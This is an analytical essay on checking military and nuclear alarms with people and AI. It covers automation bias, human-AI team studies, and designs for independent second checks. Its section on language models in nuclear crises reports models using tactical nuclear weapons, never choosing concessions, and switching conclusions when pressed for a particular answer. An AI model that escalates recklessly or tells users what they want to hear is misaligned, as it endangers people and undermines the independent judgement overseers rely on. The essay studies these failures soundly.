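Some people judge well almost at once. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed American fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options. An experienced commander recognised a fire as a familiar type, thought of the usual response, imagined carrying it out, and gave the order if nothing seemed likely to go wrong. On this account, expertise saves time because an expert's first idea is usually good enough.

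Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes an air defence case from the 1991 Gulf War. Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer Gloucester, saw a radar contact coming from the Kuwaiti coast and believed almost immediately that it was a missile. American attack aircraft often returned along a similar route at a similar speed and looked much the same on radar. The ship shot the object down, and it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile. Riley couldn't explain how he had known. Klein's team suggested that the missile flew lower than the aircraft, so the radar first picked it up farther from the coast than usual. Riley had watched enough aircraft return to sense the difference.

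That guess was correct, but the men on Vincennes who wrongly reported an F-14 also seemed sure of themselves. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice in learning them, with prompt and clear feedback.

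A missile-warning officer meets these conditions only in part. The officer may see many test launches and harmless heat sources and learn afterwards what each one was, which is enough to become expert at recognising common false alarms. But nobody has had practice with a real nuclear attack, and exercises show only what their planners think one would look like. An officer's quick judgement that a signal is sunlight on clouds may therefore deserve more trust than an equally quick judgement that it is an attack.

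The officer may not feel the difference. McDermott (2026) discusses four biases that can affect decisions about nuclear deterrence. One is the illusion of validity, unjustified confidence in a judgement because the evidence seems to fit together. Another is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, which could mislead the people who write the timetable for a check as easily as those who carry it out.

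### What happens to advice when time is short

Under time pressure, people might accept a machine's advice to save effort, or ignore it because considering it takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that support each possibility. Rice and colleagues, in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), found that people depended more on automation when they had less time, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people relied on it less.

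Related work on finding targets in drone images suggests why depending on software can be useful. People with plenty of time often overruled highly reliable software and did worse than the software would have done alone. When they had to hurry, they followed it more and their results improved. With unreliable software, hurrying made their results worse. A later experiment suggested that time pressure helped only if the target was hard to find.

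Rieger and Manzey's paper, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describes two experiments on luggage screening in which participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked unaided, and others had advice from software of high or low reliability. Time pressure never improved overall performance. The software could reduce the harm to performance from time pressure, but only if its advice came after the person had made their own assessment.

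The two sets of results may both be right, since the tasks, the time available and the quality of the advice all differed. In the model above, advice seen first gives one side a head start, which saves time if the software is usually right, while advice seen afterwards counts as one more piece of evidence. A commander can't infer from either result how a particular crew will react to a particular display.

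Using software more often does not necessarily mean thinking less. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions with a planning tool, and tightened the timing towards the end. Participants used the automation significantly more often under pressure, but there was no statistically significant change in how they solved the problem.

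### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, on a task from their own profession. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Everyone judged 20 images alone, and again at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. The system's cell detections were highly accurate on about half the images and contained many errors on the rest. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half the images and no time limit for the others.

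| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 percentage points | 15.3 percentage points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 percentage points | 12.2 percentage points |
| Shift towards the AI's estimate (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers reversed after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversed cases | 19.4 percentage points | 27.8 percentage points |

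To count reversals, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a common kind of DNA test. Participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. The time limit made no difference to this rate, but it did move participants' estimates slightly closer to the AI's, by a statistically significant amount. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

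As with the West Point cadets, the 7% understates the danger of wrong advice, because it is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI was right. Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made the mistakes more severe, increasing them from 19.4 points to 27.8. But they had only 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied so widely that the difference could easily be due to chance.

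They also found 29 cases in which correct advice reversed a wrong answer, fewer than the 38 harmful reversals, even though the AI reduced the average error. This can happen because an estimate can move closer to the truth and stay on the same side of 25%, while a small move in the wrong direction can cross it. The difference between average error and reversals would also matter to a military user, because the decision to fire depends on a threshold too.

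The AI round always came second, and nobody repeated the task without AI. Some answers would probably have changed on a second try anyway, since pathologists' estimates of this kind vary a lot. Still, it is believable that the ten-second limit did little harm, because pathologists make these estimates quickly in ordinary work and could find everything they needed in the picture, without telephoning anyone.

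### Fifteen minutes as president

A president has more time than a ship's crew but depends on other people for most of the check. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of people making the president's launch decision in virtual reality and of interviews with them afterwards. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, reports that the researchers collected the data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021.

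The journalist Julian Borger went through the simulation that December. In Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a siren interrupts a quiet moment in the Oval Office and a military aide leads the president to an underground room. Officials report with high confidence that 299 Russian missiles are on their way, probably towards the American missile silos, and may kill two million people. The aide sets out three options:

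| Option | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|
| Limited strike on nuclear forces | 5–15 million |
| Full strike on nuclear forces | 10–25 million |
| Strike that also includes leaders and war industries | 30–45 million |

*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a VR simulation in which the clock starts at 15 minutes. When a general told Borger to watch it, 12 minutes and 44 seconds remained, and he had not yet started to question the warning. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and he was still struggling to follow the briefing over the siren. It took him a few minutes to remember that he could order someone to turn it off.

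Borger then asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning. His aides said it was impossible to know. The adviser, who had arrived by then, remembered something in the daily brief about the warning network repelling a cyberattack. Borger rejected all three options and ordered a strike only if the first missiles landed, confirming the attack. Weiner told him that other participants also "wished they knew more" or found something unclear, but felt pressure to decide anyway. She thought some chose an option just to end the experience.

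Most participants launched, but published figures differ on how many. According to a press account, 90% of 79 people did, or about 71. Riles says two-thirds in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, her notes to an interview with Weiner. The figures may describe different groups, since Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the work as an experiment and two controlled observations. In 2021, Kütt told Borger that the great majority chose one of the three options, which fits either figure. Checking the transcripts could resolve the difference.

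The study shows how people choose under a deadline, not how well they check an alarm. The simulation ends without revealing whether the attack was real, so participants could not be right or wrong about the alarm. The published descriptions also do not mention a comparison group with unlimited time. Without one, nobody can tell how many launches were caused by the deadline and how many by the briefing, the pressure to respond or an existing belief in retaliation.

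The list of options probably caused some of the decisions to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment by Weiner, in which more people declined to launch if the list included "don't launch". Some who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths chose not to strike. A president can always decline, but may not think of it if nobody mentions it. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente also want "pause and verify" printed beside the strike options. This would take up the president's time only if the president chose to pause.

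Practice could shorten some of Borger's delays. A president who had rehearsed would know how to silence the siren and what the three options meant. The researchers told Borger they had found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills. Even with practice, though, Borger would have needed people who could inspect the sensors to tell him whether someone had hacked them.

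### Whether any minimum time makes sense

A single minimum checking time for all alarms would be hard to defend. Two minutes is far longer than anyone needs to read an altitude, but much too short for radar to confirm a distant missile launch. An American warning crew can use its three minutes to check whether the satellites are working properly, but it may have to report before ground radar can detect anything.

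Mathematical models do not establish how long a person needs to check an alarm. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a preprint, treats decision time as reducing errors caused by stress and bias, and proposes a critical threshold beyond which deterrence may fail.

To turn that threshold into minutes, someone would have to measure how quickly errors fall as real officers get more time. The experiments above measured this only for short visual tasks.

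It is easier to justify a minimum time for one particular check than for all checks. An air-defence unit could choose a check, such as comparing a track with a second radar, and time its crews in unannounced drills that mix real threats with false alarms. Some drills should include a dead telephone line or a missing officer. The unit could then set the minimum at the time within which nearly all crews finish and answer correctly. The average time would be too short, because many checks take longer. A single fast check would also be a poor guide, because times can vary widely. NORAD formally rejected the false warning of 6 June 1980 about eight times faster than the one three days earlier.

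Commanders can then compare that figure with the decision window. If the check takes 35 seconds and the window is 60, the officer has time for it. If the window is 15 seconds, the officer might still catch an obvious mistake on the screen, but the unit should not count on a comparison with the second radar. The unit would have to make that comparison before the alarm, give the crew a faster link, or accept that the machine's classification will usually decide whether the weapon fires.

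## Does a person working with a machine do better than the machine alone?

A check that fits into the decision window is worth having only if the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone. Researchers say a pair shows complementarity, or synergy, when it does better than either member alone. It shows augmentation, a weaker result, when it does better than the person alone. Suppose an officer is right 70% of the time, the software 90%, and the officer using the software 85%. The software has augmented the officer, but if only accuracy mattered, it would be better to use the software alone.

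### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

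Pairs did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever member was better alone, by 0.23.

| Experiments | Pair compared with its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |

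The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Judging an alarm is a decision task. People who argue for a human in the loop also usually assume that the machine is the better detector, and pairs lost the most under that condition.

One study in the collection used the same screen design and pool of participants for several tasks, with software that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and people with the software got 69%, four points below the software alone. In identifying birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. In more than 95% of the systems they collected, the person made the final decision after seeing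 the AI's advice, so a poor judge could overrule good advice.

For an air-defence crew, it therefore matters whether the person or the software is better at each judgement. Software may be much better at following forty tracks at once, but an officer who has watched the same airway for a year may be better at recognising a late airliner.

The averages cover very different experiments on students, doctors and online workers. They also slightly understate how well pairs do by comparison, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. A more serious limitation for military use is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose software judges 1,000 tracks and makes 20 mistakes, all airliners labelled as missiles. With a human reviewer, the total rises to 30, but only two are airliners labelled as missiles and the other 28 are small drones that get through.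 The pair is less accurate, but most navies would probably prefer it.

### Newer models, and combining judgements by formula

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, the 0.35 gap falls to 0.20. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some coding errors may remain.

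Pairs did better in both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the 2024 finding that in most experiments both the person and the AI made the whole decision, although the newer result is exploratory and doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 results but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 results. Showing the AI's confidence also made no significant difference in the 2024 results, which is discouraging for the Pentagon's plan to attach confidence scores to missile warnings.

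A reply to the 2024 paper, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), points out that synergy is well documented when independent human and AI judgements are combined statistically. Researchers understand much less about when it arises as people interact with an AI's output. The reply recommends that researchers pay more attention in their experiments to whether people learn from working with the AI.

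In an invented example of what a formula can do, a test contains equal numbers of missiles and aircraft. The software is right 84% of the time and an officer 69%. Their errors are independent, and both report how sure they are.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 69% |
| Officer, choosing at random whenever the two disagree | 77% |
| Software alone | 84% |
| Formula that weights both judgements by the strength of their evidence | 87% |

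Even an officer who is much less accurate than the software overall can add something, because the officer is sometimes confident when the software is unsure. If both could answer only "missile" or "aircraft", without saying how confident they were, the best formula would always follow the software, and the officer would add nothing. The formula also requires an estimate of how reliable each of them is. Exercises and old radar recordings can provide that for air defence, but nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack.

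### Breast-cancer screening

Medicine has much larger tests on real cases. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which software helped decide how many radiologists should read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Jessie Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

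According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The ASCO Post reports that among the 105,934 women in the trial, AI-supported reading detected 29% more cancers without raising the false-positive rate, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. According to epocrates, 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups received a correct all-clear.

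HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI system was no worse by this measure, and it did, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. Together with the detection figures, these rates imply that screening caught about 80% of cancers in the AI group and 74% in the other. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group may have been slow-growing ones that would not have caused trouble before the next screening.

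The trial is good evidence for one way of dividing the work, in which a radiologist sees every image and the software directs a second reader to the riskiest ones. No group had the software read alone, so the trial can't establish complementarity. The radiologists may have improved on the software's results or made them slightly worse. The trial also doesn't contradict the experiment in which deliberately wrong AI suggestions misled experienced radiologists.

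Screening is easier than combat for several reasons. The trial's figures imply that ordinary screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, so radiologists and software developers have plenty of real cases to learn from. A suspicious mammogram leads to more tests, while a suspicious radar track may lead to a missile launch. If screening misses a cancer, the patient usually returns with symptoms and the hospital learns of its mistake, whereas an army may never find out that it bombed the wrong house.

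Unlike a tumour, an enemy can also try to get a low score. If a military assigned a second reviewer only to high-scoring tracks, an enemy who learned to imitate a low-scoring track would fool the software and avoid the second reviewer. Screening is a better comparison for reviewing long target lists than for defending a ship under attack.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

In September 2025 the US Air Force ran DASH 3, the third in a series of experiments on human-machine teaming, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley (2026) describes the results for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. In a simulated battle, software and people drew up courses of action, such as a route for a bomber together with the refuelling aircraft and electronic support it would need. The software took less than a minute, while people typically took about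 19 minutes.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the experiments, said that the best machine solutions were 97% viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% for people. Henley doesn't say who judged viability, what standard they used or how many plans they assessed. The comparison is also unfair because it sets the best software against ordinary human performance, but the gap is large enough that the best software was probably better at this task.

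The task was planning, so the software did not have to decide whether an aircraft was hostile, and a plan can be viable even if its target is an airliner. The published figures also can't show whether people and software do better together than either does alone, because they don't include a score for plans the two made together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If people can improve such plans, the pair might do better than the software, as the results for creation tasks would suggest, but people might also spoil some of the 97%.

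The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Real planning software would also fail to account for any fact that nobody had entered. A planner who hears about the closure can correct the plan, but the software can also correct it once someone enters the closure.

### Whether only people can supply context

The claim that machines find patterns and people supply context made sense for narrow classifiers. A program that sorts radar tracks into fixed categories cannot use the news that an ally is holding an exercise, because it takes no such information as input. A general language model can read the exercise notice, the airline timetable and that morning's newspapers. Whether it could replace the officer's contribution depends on whether it can get such facts, whether it can use them, and how reliable it is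 in situations with no past examples.

Forecasting tests suggest that AI systems are already considerably able at predicting events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were about as accurate as people with unusually good forecasting records, though not clearly better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a less favourable comparison from the forecasting site Metaculus. As of May, ordinary chatbot models were approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but were far behind its professional forecasters. Systems built specially for forecasting did better.

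Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many ForecastBench questions are unlike those decision-makers face. One of its examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, which a forecaster can estimate from climate data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters for early warning because there is no long series of data on whether a nuclear-armed state will attack tonight.

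*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examined how AI models reasoned about the early stages of the 2026 war in the Middle East, which began after their training had ended, so they could not have memorised the outcome. Given information about the unfolding events, the models often reasoned well about incentives, deterrence and material limits instead of taking political speeches at face value. Asking about a new war is a better test of ability than asking about Stanislav Petrov's alarm, because his reasoning appears in many articles that may be in the model's training data.

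A model that uses context well can also be too easily swayed by the person using it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models on synthetic data with a known correct answer. The models most likely to be right when the request was neutral were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pressed for a particular answer. An officer who asks for evidence of an attack may therefore get a different assessment from one who asks what the signal is. If the assessment repeats the officer's own expectation, it can look like a second opinion, but the pair has lost the independence that would have made it better than the officer or the model alone.

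### Language models in nuclear crises

Simulations can test how models behave in nuclear crises, where there is almost no real record to learn from. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

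The models kept track of whether opponents carried out their threats, and built reputations that they later exploited. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

That 95% is less extreme than it sounds, because it counts every game in which either side used a nuclear weapon even once. An average game contained about 31 decisions, so if each had only a 5% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 80% of games would still include at least one.

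The design also pushed the results towards escalation. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises a rule that sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. The rule never made an action milder, and it caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The rule also affects one of Payne's examples of poor judgement. Gemini flagged the possibility that an opponent's empty threats concealed a real strike, but predicted only another nuclear threat, and all-out war followed. The opponent had chosen a final nuclear warning, which the rule turned into all-out war, so Gemini's prediction was better than it appeared. A clearer failure came in another game, where Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation just before GPT-5.2 deliberately chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes.

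GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A deadline meant the model knew when the game would end, not that it had less time to think. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. Even so, testing a model only in a slow-moving crisis could be very misleading about what it would recommend in an urgent one.

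Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, varied the country and wording, and asked every version five times. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

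The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that lets answers vary at random, so a developer could make a model more consistent by changing it. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and the most consistent model in these crises also chose nuclear use most often.

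Some variation was sensible. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which is relevant. Variation by language is harder to defend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same decision in different languages. Each model advised a country that was already winning and could destroy a defenceless opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a variant with an English prompt, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English reduced launches from 93% to 37%. Five of the nine models launched nearly every time in any language.

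Touchent framed the decision as a board game in which launching always won, so the rates are weak evidence about a real crisis. The change in Claude's answers is more worrying, because the language of an analysis should not affect whether a strike is justified.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, warn that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would act. We also can't assume that people are more reliable, since most participants in the virtual-reality study launched, and adding "don't launch" to a list of options changed some people's choices. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. They cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that is weak evidence that people do better in general.

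None of these three studies tested whether a model could tell if a warning was real. A model that chooses reckless responses could still be good at recognising false alarms. To test that, researchers could give the same sensor data to crews alone, models alone, and crews working with models, and include kinds of false alarm that none of them had seen before. Repeating the test with a model would show how consistent it is, and would cost far less than repeating it with officers.

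### Facts the machine was never given

Much of the context missing from past alarms was ordinary information that somebody already had. Norway had announced the research rocket it launched in 1995, and the Iranian military had cleared Flight 752 for departure. A language model given the Norwegian notice could probably have matched it to the radar track, but without the notice it would have had no more information than the radar operators.

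People often have better access to context than software does because they can telephone a colleague, overhear a conversation or remember last week's briefing. That advantage depends on how an organisation shares information, and a data link can reduce it. An operator alone in a vehicle with a dead radio may have less context than software connected to the list of cleared flights.

Some relevant knowledge never reaches a database. Panda and Reddie point out that governments' public statements overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those discussions probably don't become training data. The published literature on nuclear strategy also covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. A model trained on these sources might overestimate how likely a rival is to attack, and so be too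 likely to classify a false alarm as a real attack.

A senior official who has taken part in private talks with the rival government could correct the model's estimate. A duty officer with three minutes to assess the alarm has probably read the same public statements the model was given, and so is less likely to know anything that would correct it.

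## What makes verification independent, and how can it be built in?

A duty officer and a language model that know a rival only from the same public statements may agree because they make the same mistake. A second check is independent if its errors have different causes from the first check's. Missile-warning staff have long tried to achieve this by comparing two kinds of sensor.

### Two sensors that use different physics

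Dual phenomenology means confirming a missile launch with sensors that respond to different physical effects. The United States relies mainly on infrared satellites and radar for this, according to Richter and Tom (2026) in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

Harmless events that cause a false alarm in one sensor rarely cause one in the other. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket's exhaust, but it doesn't return a radar echo. The old rocket body that registered as a missile on the Mount Hebo radar in 1979 returned a real echo, but it had no burning engine for a satellite to detect.

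| | Infrared satellite | Ground radar |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | Heat from the engine | An echo from the object |
| Warning of an ICBM | About 30 minutes | About 10 minutes, or up to 20 from forward sites |
| Possible false alarm | Sunlight on clouds | A falling rocket body |
| Possible miss | A cruise missile, which gives off little heat | Anything below the horizon |

The warning times come from Podvig's *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994). The American satellites scan the whole Earth every ten seconds, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, so they can report a launch almost at once. A radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon, even from forward sites in Britain, Greenland and Alaska. Waiting for radar therefore takes 10 to 20 of the 30 minutes. In Blair's timeline, a radar that took the full 20 minutes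 would report just as the launch order had to go out.

A radar's failure to detect a missile is useful evidence only if the radar covers the path the missile would take. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines American warning procedures from 2011, which the military may since have replaced. Under these procedures, a type of sensor gets the top rating even if it leaves up to 25% of the threat area uncovered. The Soviet Union never completed its radar network and, as Podvig notes, could not follow the two-sensor principle strictly. Russia later ran short of satellites, and *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, the website of Podvig's research project, reported in September 2010 that only two were left.

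Dual phenomenology also works less well for weapons that do not fly like ordinary ballistic missiles. Mitchell Institute's *Space Based Early Warning* (2022) says that the infrared satellites of the time could not track a hypersonic glider after it separated from its rocket. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes a Soviet weapon, deployed in 1967, that travelled through orbit to bypass America's north-facing radars. Radar might have detected it only five minutes before impact, according to The Space Review. Commanders who required confirmation from both sensors could miss a real attack with such weapons.

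### How two channels become one

Using two sensors that work on different physical principles protects only against errors that arise before their channels meet. The false missile warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 arose later, in NORAD's computers and communications equipment, so it mattered that some command posts also had a separate route to the sensor data.

According to *On the Radar*, nuclear warning systems were largely isolated from conventional ones during the Cold War. Hayes shows that by 2011 the same satellites and ground stations served both nuclear warning and regional commanders. Regional warning deliberately accepts more false alarms in exchange for speed, because short-range missiles arrive so soon. If the nuclear and regional systems both report a launch, they may be passing on the same satellite's reading.

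The procedures also call for two satellites to observe a launch from different angles. This improves the estimate of the missile's position and can expose a fault in one satellite. It won't help if the same ground software misinterprets both sets of data.

Software that merges sensor readings into one result can hide a disagreement between the sensors. For example, a display might show that the combined evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by 100. Two sensors that each multiply the odds by 10 would produce that figure. A satellite that multiplies the odds by 1,000 would also produce it if a radar divided them by 10 because it found nothing where it would normally detect a missile. In the first case the sensors agree, but in the second the radar result suggests that the satellite is wrong. An officer who sees only the combined figure can't tell which case it is.

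Richter and Tom see this risk in China, where military researchers hope to merge data from several sensors with machine learning. Merging reduces noise and lets the system keep working if one sensor fails. But assessing each kind of sensor's data separately, and treating the merged result only as advice, would keep the second check. Richter and Tom find few signs of this approach in Chinese military writing, though they cannot say with confidence what China's rules require. The Pentagon's planned AI engine for missile warning would also merge satellite and radar data, so its designers also have to decide whether to keep separate assessments.

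A single source can also look like several. The American network sends each report by a fast route and a slower, more survivable one, and software has to delete the second copy. Hayes also describes "double release" errors, in which one station reports a single missile under two track numbers. Computers can catch many such duplicates, but claims that people have rewritten, such as the chatbot's conclusion about the Chinese ship, are harder to trace. If each claim carried a note of its original source, a commander could tell when several people were relying on the same one.

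A system that handles accidents well may still fail against deception, because an enemy can look for errors that get past both channels. Falcone and colleagues suggest that a major nuclear power might feed false data into a warning system to hide real missiles and leave less time for a response, while a terrorist group or weaker state might use false data to fake an attack and start a war between others. Faking both the heat and the radar echo of an attack would be difficult without launching rockets, so the software that handles both kinds of data is probably the easier target.

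An attacker could also disable one of the sensors. *Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) shows how X-rays from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could make the air absorb radar signals and blind a warning radar. The lack of a radar detection would then not be evidence against an attack, although the explosion itself would be strong evidence of one.

### What reviewers see, and when

Reviewers need to see the evidence behind an alarm and know how old it is. Falcone and colleagues imagine a warning sergeant in 2028 who used to check alarms against raw sensor data, until new machine-learning tools made the data inaccessible. A better display would show the satellite and radar assessments side by side, with the time of each reading and whether a radar covers the path. For a proposed bombing target, it would show when somebody last confirmed what the building was used for. That date might have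 exposed the apparently outdated record at Minab.

Showing decision-makers everything could make matters worse. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm them with information in a crisis. In the spacecraft experiment, many participants made a wrong diagnosis even though they had access to every reading. A short list of conflicts between sources would probably be more useful than unlimited data. The main work is redesigning the displays and maintaining a route to the sensor data that bypasses the new software.

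Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This order helped in Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiments. Reviewers may still abandon a correct answer when they see the advice, as some people did in the aircraft-identification studies, but a commander can use the first answer if it is on record. In the earlier example of a calm watch, an independent reviewer's "yes" raised the chance that an alarm was real from 1% to 16%. If the reviewer sees the machine's verdict first and changes 10% of would-be "no" answers to "yes", a "yes" raises the chance to only 6%. The cadets in the aircraft studies gave up correct answers at about that 10% rate. At the civilians' rate of about 35%, a "yes" raises the chance to about 2%.

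An officer who has just heard an alarm already knows the machine's result. To get an unbiased judgement, a warning centre could regularly send reviewers a mixture of live data, past false alarms and simulated attacks, so that they could not infer an alarm from a request for an assessment. This would take staff time every day but would also give reviewers practice. Engineers would have to keep the simulations off the live warning displays, where a simulated attack appeared in November 1979.

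Senior officers can influence a reviewer as much as a machine can. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop that simulated a nuclear crisis. People trusted AI advice when it supported their existing views and dismissed it when it contradicted them, and participants noted that hierarchical cultures can silence dissent. The workshop was not a controlled experiment, but asking junior officers to record their views before the commander speaks would be an easy precaution.

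### Software that checks other software

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using several AI algorithms trained on different data, so that one bad dataset does not affect them all. Engineers would also have to keep each model from receiving the others' output or the merged result. Giving one model only satellite data and another only radar data would keep the two sensors independent for longer.

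The models could still fail together. Real attacks are so rare that developers have to train the models on simulations, and Falcone and colleagues point out that these simulations depend on intelligence about enemy missiles. If the intelligence is wrong, every model trained on it may misinterpret the same launch. Developers could test for shared errors by replaying recorded false alarms and counting how often two models are wrong about the same one.

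Requiring two models to agree before confirming an attack also increases misses. If the models are independent and each misses 5% of attacks, almost 10% of attacks will go unconfirmed. Commanders therefore need to decide in advance what to do when the models disagree.

Another safeguard is to let software flag reasons to doubt an alarm but never raise the alert level. Agahi describes some possible checks, such as comparing a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles. The software could also flag inconsistencies like those of June 1980. Its mistakes would then waste time and attention, but if it could also cancel alarms, they would lead to missed attacks, and an enemy could try to make a real attack look like a faulty sensor.

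This rule limits what the software can do, but not how it affects people's beliefs. Suppose the software raises doubts about 80% of false alarms and 10% of real ones. On the calm watch, a doubt lowers the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to about 0.1%, and the absence of a doubt raises it to about 4%. Officers would then have good reason to treat the absence of a doubt as some evidence of an attack, unless the software shared its errors with the original detector. These rates are invented, and trials with warning crews would have to measure the real ones.

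### Looking for an innocent explanation

The American procedures from 2011 required operators in the regional system to take two separate actions before releasing a missile report, such as pressing a button twice. This prevents accidental releases, but the same person acts both times on the same evidence. As Hayes notes, a site commander could also drop the second action in a crisis.

A second team could start by assuming the alarm is false and look for its cause, such as a research rocket, a falling satellite, an exercise or stray test data. Under the 2011 procedures, the American missile warning centre must give regional commanders a "worst case" account and identify information known to be false. A separate team would balance the emphasis on the worst case. In January 1995, such a team might have found Norway's launch notice.

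A determined team can nearly always think of an innocent explanation for an alarm, so it should also have to say what evidence would support that explanation. If the team thinks an exercise caused the alarm, for instance, it should be able to find an order for the exercise or a unit taking part. The team also has to be on duty when an alarm comes. A week has 168 hours, so staffing two posts around the clock requires at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave and training.

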